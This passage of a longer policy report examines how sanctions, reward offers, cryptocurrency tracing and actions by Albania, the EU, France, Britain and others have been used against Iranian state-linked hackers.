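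Two years later, on 9 September 2022, OFAC listed the ministry itself and its minister, Esmail Khatib, under the cyber order. The United States had concluded that hackers working for the MOIS disrupted Albania's government computers that July and forced the government to suspend online public services. The ministry had been under US sanctions since February 2012 for supporting terrorism and abusing human rights, so another freeze could have little effect on it. SC Magazine's *US sanctions Iran for cyberattacks, ransomware on critical infrastructure* (2022) pointed out that existing sanctions already prevented or impeded the Iranian government's dealings with Americans. The listing did allow OFAC to use the cyber order against people who acted for the ministry, starting with Khatib. It also put the US accusation that the ministry was behind the Albanian attack on record, in a statement collected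 in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Intelligence Ministry* (2022).

In April 2024 OFAC sanctioned four men and two contractors, Mehrsam Andisheh Saz Nik and Dadeh Afzar Arman. It called both companies fronts for the IRGC-CEC, six of whose officials it had listed two months earlier. The hackers allegedly targeted more than a dozen American companies and government bodies, including the Treasury. Mehrsam Andisheh Saz Nik had previously operated as Mahak Rayan Afraz, which employed three of the men during the alleged campaign. A listed company remains sanctioned if it changes its name, but banks and suppliers won't know to avoid the successor until OFAC identifies it.

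The announcement was also aimed at ordinary Iranians. The Treasury said that managers and key staff at such companies know whom they work for, but much of the Iranian public does not. Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, warned employees who stayed that they risked "a lifetime as an international fugitive from justice". The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Cyberattacks* (2024) reproduces both statements. Job applicants in Tehran can search for a company's name, so this warning might reach people who would never be affected by a frozen bank account in New York.

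### Whole sectors, August 2026

Listing people one by one is slow. On 24 August 2026, OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(i) of Executive Order 13902* (2026) made anyone operating in Iran's technology, digital-asset (mainly cryptocurrency), aviation, gold or shipping sectors liable to sanctions. The executive order already covered sectors including manufacturing, finance and oil.

The Treasury justified the technology measure by citing Iran's efforts to get advanced technology for its weapons programmes, not its hacking. But the measure could still help OFAC sanction a hacking contractor, because OFAC could show that the company works in Iran's technology sector without having to prove that the IRGC or the MOIS hired it. OFAC can also sanction a foreign supplier, and Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, notes that this applies even if the supplier has no connection to the United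 States.

Orrick is more skeptical, arguing that the determinations mainly warn foreign companies and banks where enforcement is coming next and do not fundamentally expand OFAC's already broad powers. China, the largest buyer of Iranian oil, has condemned the measures as illegal. Orrick expects their effect to depend on whether the United States will punish large Chinese companies as well as small ones.

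### Following the cryptocurrency

Hackers often receive cryptocurrency from ransoms, thefts or customers. Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain, shows the sending and receiving addresses for every payment but not their owners' names. If OFAC publishes an address as belonging to a listed person, exchanges anywhere can check whether a customer's coins came from it.

When OFAC listed five hackers in August 2026, four of them defendants in the Mabna case, it also published 30 cryptocurrency addresses. In *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), TRM Labs, a company that sells cryptocurrency-tracing software, estimated that these addresses had received about $16.8 million since January 2018. Ten addresses belonging to one man, Keyvan Fayyaz, accounted for $15.5 million of this. TRM Labs reported that only $202,662 in total was left in the 30 addresses.

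The $16.8 million is a commercial firm's estimate, and it doesn't measure what the men earned. If a man moves the same coins from one of his addresses to another, they can count twice. TRM suggests that Fayyaz may have acted as a treasurer for the hacking business, which would mean that much of the money belonged to others. (The firm also describes all five of the newly listed men as Mabna defendants. The Treasury counts four, as does DiMolfetta (2026), in *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches*.)

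OFAC can freeze only the money still in the wallets, and about 99 percent of the funds had been moved out by the time TRM looked. Fayyaz's addresses were still receiving funds on 20 August, two days after prosecutors published the charges and four days before the sanctions. Publishing charges before sanctions gives a hacker time to empty his wallets, although the totals do not show whether anyone did so that week.

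A listing works much better when the owner keeps savings in a form that a company can freeze. In April 2026 OFAC listed two addresses associated with Iran's central bank, and Tether, a company that issues a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, froze about $344 million held at them. One address had never sent money out, and the other had sent less than $16 million of the more than $228 million it received, according to TRM Labs' *OFAC Sanctions Crypto Addresses Associated with the Central Bank of Iran*. Tether can block its own tokens at an address, but nobody can do this with Bitcoin. A listing therefore stops a Bitcoin owner only when he tries to spend or exchange the coins with someone who obeys the sanctions.

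Hackers in Tehran who hold cryptocurrency usually need to convert it into rials to pay expenses such as rent, so sanctions on exchanges can also put pressure on them. On 2 June 2026, OFAC listed Nobitex, Iran's largest exchange, and three competitors. Nobitex handled more than half of the cryptocurrency entering Iran in 2025, including transactions for wallets associated with IRGC-affiliated ransomware hackers, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iran’s Largest Digital Asset Exchange for Terror Finance*. Two of the competitors, Wallex and Bitpin, together handled another 22 percent.

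Americans already had to block any of these exchanges' property in their possession, because US rules treat Iranian exchanges as Iranian banks, as OFAC (2026) had explained a month earlier. The change mainly affected foreigners. An exchange in another country that provides services to Nobitex can now be added to the list itself, and a bank that knowingly handles a significant transaction for Nobitex can lose its US accounts, as OFAC's *Are non-U.S. persons exposed to sanctions for dealing with digital asset exchanges* (2026) explains. A hacker can still sell coins to Nobitex for rials in Tehran, but Nobitex will find it harder to resell them abroad and could pass the cost on to its customers.

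People can get around sanctions by using cryptocurrency exchanges. In August OFAC listed Shelbit, an exchange with companies in Georgia, Poland and the Emirates. IRGC addresses had sent it more than $1 million and received more than $2 million from it, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Crypto Exchanges Funding Iran’s IRGC and Enabling Illicit Finance*. The Emirati regulator had taken action against Shelbit's local company in January 2025 and again in July 2026, but it was still in business. TRM also traced hundreds of thousands of dollars from one Mabna defendant, Behzad Mesri, to a large exchange, where he probably cashed out. OFAC first listed Mesri in March 2018, but TRM does not date the transfers, so they may have happened before he was sanctioned.

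### Servers and software accounts

A hacker also needs servers, web addresses and email accounts outside Iran, since traffic from Iran would look suspicious to many victims. Hosting companies and registrars subject to US law must refuse listed customers, and foreign ones with American business have good reason to do the same.

The ransomware group that OFAC listed in 2022 regularly dealt with such companies. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors for Roles in Ransomware Activity* (2022), Khatibi and a colleague leased servers, and another man, Mansour Ahmadi, registered a domain that the group used to keep control of a New Jersey town's computer. If Ahmadi tried to register another domain under his own name, an American registrar would have to refuse him.

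A sanctioned hacker would be unlikely to use his own name, though. Two of the men listed in April 2024 had allegedly obtained servers and other accounts with a stolen identity, including a copy of a real person's passport. Hosting companies check customers' names against the list, and the passport's owner wasn't on it. To close these accounts, the companies need the technical details of the servers and email addresses as well as the hacker's name. A listing makes foreign services harder to buy, but it may have little effect on a hacker who already uses a false identity.

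### Victims who pay a ransom

Ransomware creates an unusual problem because OFAC can punish the victim for paying. The 2022 group broke into companies' networks, turned on BitLocker (Microsoft's disk-encryption program) and demanded money for the keys. Its early victims included a law firm, an accounting firm and a construction contractor. In June 2021 it encrypted at least one device at a children's hospital, though officials warned the hospital before the attack affected patients.

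Paying such a group after OFAC has listed its members is illegal without a licence. A victim can be liable even if it did not know who attacked it, and a small accounting firm will rarely know. But OFAC treats a prompt and full report to law enforcement as a strong point in the victim's favour, and such reports also give the FBI evidence it might not otherwise get.

This may be the most direct way a listing can cost a hacker money. His victims have American bank accounts even if he doesn't, and their lawyers, insurers and ransom negotiators will be reluctant to approve a payment. His obvious defence is to demand the ransom under a new name and from a new address, in which case the victim may pay without suspecting Iran. Victims can also decide to pay and keep quiet because of OFAC's threat, which deprives investigators of a report.

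### What a hacker paid in rials has to lose

Many of the people on the list probably have no assets in the United States to freeze. A salaried IRGC operator who is paid in rials, banks in Tehran and holidays in Iran keeps his job, flat and savings after OFAC lists him. The embargo already barred Americans from most business with him, so the listing changes little for him unless he wants to emigrate or work for a foreign company.

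Defenders of sanctions can reply that hacking is an international business even when the hackers stay at home. Contractors need foreign servers and software, and hackers who sell data or collect ransoms have to turn cryptocurrency into spendable money. TRM's figures support part of this reply. Even if its $16.8 million estimate is heavily inflated, it suggests that the Mabna defendants were not living on Iranian salaries alone. But according to the same figures, nearly all the money had left the addresses before OFAC published them. Sanctions put the most pressure on freelancers and contractors with income from abroad, making their business slower and more expensive. They put less on an operator with a government salary, because his employer can handle the servers and he has nothing to cash out.

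Broader sanctions may weaken the threat of being listed individually, because a listing deters a young programmer only if life is noticeably better for people who aren't listed. In August 2026, alongside the new sector measures, OFAC suspended licences that had allowed personal remittances and certain academic exchanges with Iran. Those restrictions apply equally to a programmer who refused to work for the IRGC.

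## What do the State Department's reward offers buy?

The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme offers up to $10 million for information such as a hacker's whereabouts. A salaried operator in Tehran may own nothing that OFAC can freeze, but his colleagues know where he lives and perhaps where he is going on holiday.

### Who can claim, and who decides

Congress created the programme in 1984 to collect tips about terrorists, and added state-directed hacking in 2017 and foreign election interference in 2021. Under the U.S. Code's *Department of State rewards program*, many of the older rewards depend on an arrest or conviction. A tip about hacking need only lead to the "identification or location" of someone who helped break the main US hacking law under a foreign government's direction or control. The department can therefore pay for a hacker's name or address even if he never leaves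 Iran.

The department can pay a reward under the hacking clause only if a state was involved, so when it makes an offer under that clause, it is also accusing a government. Prosecutors don't have to prove state involvement to convict a hacker.

The Secretary of State decides whether to pay, and must personally approve anything above $100,000. The Attorney General also has to agree if US courts could try the crime, as they usually can in hacking cases. The normal maximum for any reward is $25 million, so the $10 million limit for hackers is the department's own choice. An informant who gets less than he expected, or nothing, can't challenge that in court, because the US Code makes the Secretary's decision final.

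Government employees, including foreign ones, can't claim a reward for information they supply as part of their official duties. This rule excludes a Montenegrin police officer who finds a suspect for the FBI, but it doesn't seem to exclude an IRGC clerk who secretly passes on an address, since that isn't part of his job.

### Sending a tip and collecting the money

In July 2021 the department opened a channel for tips on Tor, a network that relays messages through several computers to hide who is communicating. The announcement, *Rewards for Justice Reward Offer for Information on Foreign Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021), also mentioned possible relocation and payment in cryptocurrency. To reach people who might know state hackers, the department set up an open Wi-Fi network called "#Rewardsnotransoms" at a security conference in Las Vegas, according to Marquardt in *State Department ‘pushing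 the envelope’ by offering Dark Web informants cryptocurrency rewards*. Officials told Marquardt that tips had arrived within weeks, that informants could choose their cryptocurrency, and that the programme still delivered "suitcases full of cash".

An informant who stayed in Iran would have difficulty collecting the money. Tor hides whom he is writing to, but not necessarily that he is using Tor. He would need an exchange to turn a large cryptocurrency payment into rials, and he would have to explain the money to anyone who noticed it. He would also have to wait, because the Secretary of State must notify two congressional committees at least 15 days before paying in cryptocurrency.

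Relocation would solve most of these problems. Informants and their families may be eligible, and the department keeps their identities confidential, according to an editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster. The law lets the Secretary protect an informant's spouse, parents, siblings and children, and any relatives who live with them. But they would all have to leave Iran first, preferably without raising suspicion.

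### The offers on Iranian hackers

Most of the offers accompanied or followed criminal charges or sanctions. Each was for up to $10 million, but the department did not always ask for the same information. Quoted words are from official texts.

| Announced | Subject of the offer | Information wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2022 | Seyyed Mohammad Hosein Musa Kazemi and Sajjad Kashian, charged in the 2020 election case | "information on" the two men |
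| September 2022 | Three men charged over ransom attacks | Information on the three men |
| April 2024 | Four men charged over attacks on US companies and government departments | "identification or location of the group and the defendants" |
| 2024 | Six sanctioned IRGC-CEC officials, linked to the CyberAv3ngers | "identification and location" |
| October 2024 | Four alleged members of Shahid Hemmat, an IRGC-CEC group | Information about the four men |
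| 2025 | The hackers behind the CyberAv3ngers persona | Information on the hackers |
| December 2025 | Mohammad Bagher Shirinkar and Fatemeh Sedighian Kashi of Shahid Shushtari, another IRGC-CEC group | Information that helps to identify or locate them |
| Mid-March 2026 | Nobody by name | Information on Iranians who took part in hacking the United States |
| 27 March 2026 | Handala and the company Parsian Afzar Rayan Borna | The same offer, now with two names |
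| 18 August 2026 | Five Mabna defendants | "information leading to the location of" the five |
| 3 September 2026 | Amir Yaryab, alleged head of the IRGC-CEC | His whereabouts |

The February 2022 offer, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Reward for Information on Election Hacking*, covered anyone who interferes with US elections by hacking for a foreign government, and named two employees of the contractor Emennet Pasargad. Nearly four years later, the department was still looking for people from the same organisation. Iran International's *US offers reward for information on two Iran-linked cyber actors* (2025) reports that Shahid Shushtari has operated under several names, including Emennet Pasargad, and that Shirinkar oversees it.

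"Identification" is most useful when the United States knows a hacking persona but not the people behind it, as with Handala. Hours after the FBI confirmed that Iranian hackers had broken into the personal email of its director, Kash Patel, the department reissued its March offer to include Handala, Greig reports in *State Department reissues $10 million reward for info on Iranian hackers*. The department also named Parsian Afzar Rayan Borna, an Iranian IT company with ties to the MOIS and the foreign ministry. The company allegedly helped state hackers attack Albania's government in 2022. Naming a company widens the pool of possible informants, because its accountant or a former employee may know who works there without knowing anything about Handala.

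The State Department offered the Mabna reward only for the locations of five people, since prosecutors had published their names that day. Iran Watch's copy of the announcement lists them as Behzad Mesri, Mojtaba Galekuhi, Arman Kahzadian, Keyvan Fayaz and Saber Shahbazi Ballojeh. All five were new to the Mabna case, and the offer did not cover the nine men prosecutors first charged in 2018. Prosecutors connect four of the five to the HBO hack and three to the attacks on companies and government bodies.

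Two weeks later the department offered the same amount for Yaryab's whereabouts. It accused him of controlling the CyberAv3ngers, Shahid Hemmat and Shahid Shushtari (Greig, 2026, *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian allegedly behind cyberattacks*). The Treasury had earlier named Hamid Reza Lashgarian as head of the IRGC-CEC. If both departments were right at the time, the command has since changed leaders.

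The programme aims some of its publicity directly at possible informants. In April 2024 it posted that a tip could bring millions of dollars and "a plane ticket to somewhere new", according to Security Affairs' *US sanctioned 4 Iranian nationals*. The December 2025 appeal, "Help us take the smile off their faces", which CyberScoop quoted, seems more likely to annoy Shirinkar and Sedighian Kashi than to persuade one of their colleagues to risk prison.

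### What a location is worth

American prosecutors need to know when a suspect will be outside Iran, since they can do little with an address in Tehran. A colleague who knew about the suspect's holiday on the Montenegrin coast would have valuable information to sell, if he sent it in time for an arrest.

Like a published charge, though, a public reward offer gives the hacker a reason not to travel abroad. No public offer had named Amir Barati when police found him in Kotor. An informant might still have sent a tip under one of the general offers, but there is no public evidence of that.

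Because of the war, the United States could also use a hacker's address to target him in an attack. The State Department's *Rewards for Justice* (2004) credited the programme with information that led the United States to Saddam Hussein's sons, Uday and Qusay, whom American troops killed in a 2003 raid. There is no public evidence that the United States has used a reward tip to target an Iranian hacker, and the Mabna offer came with criminal charges, which suggests that the government wanted a trial. But neither the hackers nor anyone thinking of informing on them can be sure that a tip wouldn't be used for an attack.

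The same programme has also sought information on people who are plausible military targets. In March 2026 it offered rewards for information on Iran's new supreme leader and senior IRGC commanders, Fox News reported. The Jerusalem Post's *US targets Iranian IRGC leaders with Rewards for Justice program* reported that an August offer covered five IRGC leaders, including Majid Khademi, whom an Israeli strike had killed in April. A name on the list therefore doesn't prove that anyone is close to finding that person.

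### What the programme has paid

The State Department occasionally publishes totals for the whole programme. By June 2004 it had paid more than $56 million to 35 informants. Its 2012 page *Rewards for Justice Program* puts the total at more than $100 million to over 70 people, and by July 2021 it had paid more than $200 million to more than 100 people.

These figures average very roughly $2 million per recipient, well below the $10 million on the posters. There have been about three recipients a year across everything the programme covers, which is mostly terrorism. Even if the hacking offers worked well, they might lead to only a few payments.

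No payment for information about an Iranian hacker has been publicly confirmed. The closest thing to confirmation came in September 2022, when Bryan Vorndran, then head of the FBI's cyber division, said that offering rewards for tips about hackers had "actually born fruit". The FBI wouldn't elaborate, and the State Department has a blanket policy against confirming such payments, according to CyberScoop's *State Department bounty program for cybercriminal tips has ‘born fruit’*. Vorndran was speaking about both state hackers and criminals, so the results may have had nothing to do with Iran. IT Brew's *FBI says bounty payments for hackers are paying off* (2022) noted that it was unclear whether the money had led to any arrests.

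Payments would be an imperfect measure even if the department published them, because they would leave out unpaid sources. One official told Marquardt that a disproportionate number of the programme's sources probably never receive money but may still provide useful information.

Congress learns more about the payments than the public does. Within 30 days of each one, the Secretary has to tell the foreign affairs committees who received it, how much they got and why the information mattered, but the report can be classified. The department has been more open about some terrorism cases, such as the capture of Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, but he was in prison by then. If it confirmed that it had paid for the address of a hacker still working in Tehran, Iranian counterintelligence would start looking for whoever sold it. The public therefore can't tell from the department's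 silence whether the programme has recruited several informants in the IRGC or none.

### Do the offers make colleagues distrust one another?

A reward might harm a hacking group even if nobody claims it. In 2022, the department offered $10 million for information on Conti, a ransomware gang. Brett Callow, an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, told CyberScoop that the offer would "create fear and paranoia" and make it harder for the gang's members to work together.

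The argument suits Iranian contractors better than Conti in one respect. The department knew several of Conti's members only by nicknames such as "Tramp" and "Professor", whereas contractors who share a small office in Tehran know one another's real names, and probably a lot about one another's families and finances. Some also don't seem especially loyal. One MOIS-linked hacker allegedly took over a Bitcoin wallet, and the maximum reward is about 300 times what was in it.

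Iran executes people for spying, so an informant there would face a risk that Conti's members did not, and would take it before knowing whether he would be paid. Callow himself had asked a year earlier whether informants would trust the programme to protect their anonymity. Chris Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber diplomat, was more optimistic. He told Marquardt that even people with loose ties to a state might inform if they could do it and get paid anonymously, "because money's still king". That seems most plausible for a freelancer who already wants to emigrate and has no close family in Iran, and much less plausible for an IRGC officer whose parents live there.

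Moving abroad wouldn't remove the danger entirely. The Justice Department has accused the MOIS of using Handala's website to intimidate Iranian dissidents and journalists in the United States and elsewhere. In one message the department published, the senders claimed to have given two people's home addresses to a Mexican drug cartel and offered $250,000 to anyone who killed them.

There is no public record of an Iranian state hacker defecting in response to a reward offer, or of Iran arresting someone for trying to claim one. Insiders may have supplied the material in leaks such as the APT35 papers and the names published by anti-government groups, or outsiders may have stolen it by hacking. Either way, the leakers gave away information that the State Department might have paid for, and nothing public connects them to a reward. Leaks like these probably make Iranian hackers more paranoid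 than a reward poster does, because everyone in the office can see that a leak has actually happened.

Iranian officials have said little about the offers. When the Mabna reward came out, Iran's mission to the United Nations did not immediately answer a request for comment on the charges, The Jerusalem Post reported. State television has continued to promote Handala. In June 2026, less than three months after the reward offer, PressTV's *Handala hacks FBI drones, threatens to target World Cup* (2026) called the group "pro-resistance" and publicised its latest claims. A monitoring group disputed some of those claims, according to CBS News' *Iran-linked group claims hack of FBI drones, threatens World Cup, monitor says*. The government doesn't seem worried about the offer, although a security service that suspected an informant would be unlikely to say so on television.

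A hunt for informants inside the IRGC-CEC or the MOIS would be the best evidence for Callow's argument, since it would take up the hackers' time and weaken their trust in one another. But such a hunt would now be hard to attribute to the rewards, because Israel has been killing IRGC commanders in air strikes, which gives Iranian counterintelligence a far more urgent reason to find out who has been leaking their addresses.

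## What have other governments done?

Albania punished Iran in 2022 by cutting diplomatic relations, an option the United States no longer had because it had cut them in 1980. Most other governments have relied on sanctions and public accusations, though Sweden and France have also opened criminal investigations.

### Albania closes the embassy

Albania is a NATO member with fewer than three million people. It shelters a few thousand members of the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an exiled opposition group that Iran's government considers terrorist. On 15 July 2022, about a week before a planned conference at the group's camp, hackers encrypted and wiped Albanian government computers. The government had to take down e-Albania, the website people used for most public services. Homeland Justice, the MOIS persona, claimed the attack and published stolen files. The FBI found that the hackers had entered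 the network about 14 months earlier.

On 7 September Albania cut relations with Iran over the cyberattack, and Prime Minister Edi Rama gave the Iranian embassy's staff 24 hours to leave. No country is known to have cut relations over a cyberattack before. The United States and Britain blamed Iran the same day, and NATO's governing council condemned the attack the next day. Iran denied responsibility. US Cyber Command later sent a team to search Albanian networks for intruders. Rama considered invoking Article 5, the NATO clause that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but decided not to.

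Within days of the expulsion, hackers struck the system that Albania's border police use to record arrivals and departures. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency judged that this was probably retaliation for the accusation and the break in relations. Homeland Justice later claimed attacks on the Albanian parliament and a telephone company in December 2023, the national statistics institute in early 2024 and the city of Tirana in June 2025. In July 2026 the State Department still considered Albania a target of Iranian hacking, according to 24 ore's *SHBA*. According to Abc News' *Shqipëria e para në botë për sigurinë kibernetike”, Rama*, Rama said the following month that Tehran's attacks fail every day, which implies that they continue.

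None of the later attacks seems to have done as much damage as the first. The attackers may have held back, but Albania had also received a lot of help with its defences. The attack statistics don't show which explanation is right. Albania counted more than 14.6 million attempted attacks in the first half of 2026, but the authorities did not say where they came from or whether any succeeded, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania Records More Than 14.6 Million Cyberattack Attempts in First Half* (2026). Figures this large usually include automated probes that every network receives.

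Expulsion didn't work as a deterrent here for several reasons. Closing an embassy deprives Iran of a diplomatic post and cover for its spies, but the hackers don't work there. Albania had already expelled four Iranian diplomats, including the ambassador, between 2018 and 2020. Once a government has cut relations, it also has no further diplomatic penalty to threaten. Most importantly, the MEK stayed in Albania, so Iran still had its reason for attacking. Expulsion might still deter Iran from attacking a country where it values its embassy more, but the Albanian case can't show that.

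Albanian prosecutors, unable to arrest the hackers, asked a court in November 2022 to put five Albanian officials under house arrest for failing to keep the government's computers secure.

### How the EU sanctions hackers

The European Union can impose sanctions on hackers across its 27 member countries, though it has no police force to arrest them or court to try them. It created a sanctions regime for cyberattacks in May 2019. According to EUR-Lex's *EU restrictive measures against cyber-attacks*, the EU can list people and companies that carry out, attempt or support a cyberattack. The attack must have a significant impact and some connection outside the EU, such as foreign hackers or servers. Attacks on non-members can also qualify. Listed people face an asset freeze and a travel ban, and each member state sets its own penalties for violating the sanctions.

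A member state or the EU's foreign policy chief proposes a listing. The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, must approve it unanimously, so any one of the 27 governments can block it. A regulation then makes the asset freeze binding on banks and companies throughout the EU. *Council Regulation (EU) 2019/796* (2019) cites Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as its legal basis.

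EU ministers can sanction a hacker without proof beyond reasonable doubt, but they must publish their reasons, and a listed party can challenge them in the EU's courts. *Attribution a major challenge for EU cyber sanctions* describes the difficulty this creates. Each member state decides for itself who carried out an attack, and their intelligence services vary widely in what they can find out. The EU mostly coordinates and shares evidence. Its judges require a solid factual basis for at least one of the published reasons, and they have annulled many non-cyber sanctions listings. A government that wants a hacker listed may therefore have to reveal evidence that OFAC could keep classified.

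These hurdles help to explain why the EU has used the regime so little. It made its first listings in July 2020, against Russian, Chinese and North Korean parties. By early 2025 the list had only 17 people and four organisations, according to EUbusiness. The newsletter *March 2026 edition* (2026) reports that the total reached 19 people and seven organisations in March 2026. By comparison, OFAC had sanctioned more than 19 people in one day over Rana, an MOIS front company.

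One of the March additions was the first Iranian party on the list, the contractor Emennet Pasargad. The listing, in Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/796 concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (2026), blames it for four operations:

- breaking into a Swedish text-message service
- stealing the subscriber database of the French satirical magazine Charlie Hebdo and offering it for sale
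- hijacking advertising screens during the 2024 Paris Olympics
- interfering in the 2020 US presidential election

The EU listed the company more than three years after the Charlie Hebdo theft became public, and OFAC had already sanctioned it in 2021. The EU listed only the company, so none of its employees were banned from traveling to Europe. The decision froze the company's assets in the EU and barred Europeans from giving it money, which matters only if it had European assets or business partners.

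The published reasons also seem to contain a mistake. The Council accused Emennet Pasargad of displaying disinformation on the Olympic screens, but eight months later French investigators reported that the victim had discovered the break-in before the hackers could display anything. The other accusations would probably be enough to defend the listing in court, but the error shows how hard it is to get the details right when relying on someone else's evidence.

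The EU can avoid some of these problems by sanctioning Iranians for human rights abuses instead. In July 2026 it sanctioned Nima Salehi on these grounds. He founded Ashiyane, a hacking group that the EU accused of working closely with the IRGC and Iran's cyber police, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU sanctions Iranian judges, leading cyber group figure*. Radio Farda's *اتحادیه اروپا پنج قاضی و یک فعال سایبری ایرانی* reports that the same decision covered five judges.

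The EU has recently used its cyber sanctions more often, though mainly against Russia. In July 2026 it announced its largest package so far, against nine people and four organisations, and coordinated the announcement with Britain for the first time, according to the EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026).

### Sweden drops a case and France opens one

In the summer of 2023, hackers calling themselves Anzu Team broke into a Swedish text-message service and sent about 15,000 messages calling for revenge on protesters who had burned copies of the Quran in Sweden. In September 2024, Sweden's security service and the prosecutor Mats Ljungqvist said the IRGC was behind the hack.

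Ljungqvist had identified individual suspects but closed the case because they worked for Iran and he saw no realistic chance of extraditing them or having them prosecuted there. American prosecutors in such cases usually file charges anyway and publish the names. Sweden did not name its suspects, so other countries had no public warrant to act on, and the suspects' neighbours and future employers did not learn of the allegations. The investigation was still useful, because the EU used the same hack as grounds for sanctioning Emennet Pasargad 18 months later.

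France has gone further since a much more harmful attack on the night of 11–12 October 2026. Hackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French food retail sites, spoiling large amounts of food and causing at least 15 fires. The victims included the supermarket chains Carrefour and Leclerc. According to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026), the hackers set the target temperature to 50°C, and the losses came to several million euros.

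Four weeks later, the French government named those it held responsible in CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026). It blamed Shahid Kaveh, the IRGC-CEC unit behind the CyberAv3ngers persona, and published this evidence:

- The hackers used the same servers in the same period to scan industrial equipment made by Schneider Electric, with techniques that Shahid Kaveh had used since at least April.
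- They found their targets with FOFA, a search tool for internet-connected devices that the unit often uses.
- CyberbanNews, an online outlet that France ties to the unit, publicised the attack on 13 October.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi on the servers.

Some of these clues are weak by themselves. Anyone can use FOFA, a hacker can plant Farsi text, and a propaganda site can publicise someone else's attack. The shared servers are stronger evidence, but only if France is right about who did the scanning. Two intelligence services contributed to the report, so the government may know more than it published.

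France also summoned Iran's ambassador, and the Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation and requested international arrest warrants for the unit's leader and two deputies, Martin (2026), in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, reports. These warrants could lead to something that US charges can't. French courts can try an absent defendant, so judges could eventually examine the evidence and convict the men while they are still in Iran. (A person convicted this way can generally get a new trial if he is later caught.)

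The French report names Mahdi Lashgarian and Reza Salarvand as the unit's commanders. Martin notes that Salarvand had not been publicly identified before. The report also names Hamid Reza Lashgarian as head of the IRGC-CEC. Two months earlier, the State Department had offered a reward for Amir Yaryab, whom it identified as the head. The two allies share intelligence but have publicly disagreed about who is in charge. One government's information may be out of date, or the two may understand the command's structure differently.

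On 16 November Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot asked the EU to agree within a month on a list of more people and organisations to sanction. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said sanctions were being prepared, according to The Jerusalem Post's *France accuses Iran of cyberattacks on supermarket fridges, seeks EU sanctions*. If the EU meets that deadline, it will have acted about two months after the attack, compared with 20 months for the Olympic hack. By early December it had announced no new listings.

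### Britain, Canada and Australia

Britain replaced the EU's cyber sanctions with its own after leaving the EU. Its ministers can impose sanctions without persuading 26 other governments, as an EU member must, and need only reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was involved in a cyberattack. They have been readier to accuse Iranian hackers publicly than to sanction them. In March 2018 Britain blamed the Mabna Institute for attacks on universities on the day the United States announced its charges, and in 2022 it blamed Iran for the cyberattack on Albania.

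A cyberattack shut down a small British power generator for four days in July 2026, The Irish Times reported the next month in *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). The suspects were hackers linked to the IRGC, and the attack led to an alert for the energy sector, according to Tahir's *UK energy alert issued after Iranian cyber attack on power plant* (2026). Britain does not appear to have sanctioned or charged anyone over the attack.

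The government reacted much faster to a suspected bomb plot. On 27 September police evacuated homes near RAF Fairford, an air base that American forces use, and later arrested seven people. Xinhua's *Britain sanctions two Iranian nationals as PM links Iran to RAF Fairford* (2026) reports that on 12 October Britain sanctioned two Iranians for "hostile activity" and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Iranian involvement was "highly likely". Iran denied any part in it. The government evidently found explosives more alarming than an attack on a small generator that was back in service within a week, and it may also be harder to say publicly who attacked the generator.

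Britain also conducts offensive cyber operations, though it rarely discusses them. In November 2026 Rob Magowan, who commands the armed forces' cyber and specialist operations, confirmed the operations and said that Iran, Russia, China and North Korea would face consequences for their hacking. Gooya News' *حمله سایبری بریتانیا به جمهوری اسلامی* (2026) reports that no senior British commander had previously spoken publicly about such operations against these four countries. The operations are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Iran has felt any effect.

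Canada and Australia have mostly contributed to technical warnings. Australian, Canadian and British agencies co-signed an advisory on the methods of a group of Iranian hackers on 14 September 2022, the same day American prosecutors charged three Iranians over ransom attacks. In October 2024, Canadian and Australian agencies signed another advisory about Iranian hackers who guessed passwords to get into critical infrastructure.

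Other governments' strongest measures against the IRGC were not responses to hacking. Canada put the IRGC on its terrorism list in June 2024. Australia expelled Iran's ambassador in August 2025 after blaming Iran for arson attacks on a synagogue and a restaurant, and listed the IRGC as a state sponsor of terrorism that November. These listings can affect hackers who hope to emigrate. But the IRGC takes conscripts, so a rule against its members can also apply to men who did their compulsory service there and never hacked anyone.

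### What a joint accusation adds

Governments often accuse Iran together. This makes it harder for Tehran to dismiss the charge as an American invention, and it protects a small country from being singled out for retaliation. A joint warning is also more likely to reach network administrators, because it comes from their own government.

Governments that sign a statement of attribution may not have checked the evidence themselves. After the Fairford incident the foreign ministers of 29 countries said they "recognize" Britain's attribution. In 2022 NATO's council similarly "acknowledged" that Albania and other members had blamed Iran. Governments can use either word to express support without claiming that each of them reached the conclusion independently. Statements of solidarity commit them to even less. In November 2026, for example, Albania's foreign minister, Ferit Hoxha, backed France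 and cited his own country's experience, according to *Hoxha për sulmet kibernetike në Francë* (2026).

The table compares what each government has publicly done about Iranian hacking.

| Government | Criminal cases against the hackers | Sanctions over hacking | Other steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albania | None known | Follows EU listings | Cut diplomatic relations |
| EU | Cannot prosecute | Emennet Pasargad, 2026 | Joint statements |
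| France | Investigation opened and arrest warrants requested, 2026 | Through the EU | Named units and commanders |
| Sweden | Investigation closed, 2024 | Through the EU | Blamed the IRGC |
| Britain | None known | None known | Public accusations, joint advisories |
| Canada | None known | None known | Joint advisories |
| Australia | None known | None known | Joint advisories |

All six countries could charge a hacker under their own laws. Most have left this to the United States, which has more investigators and easier access to American companies' records.

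### Where an Iranian engineer can still go

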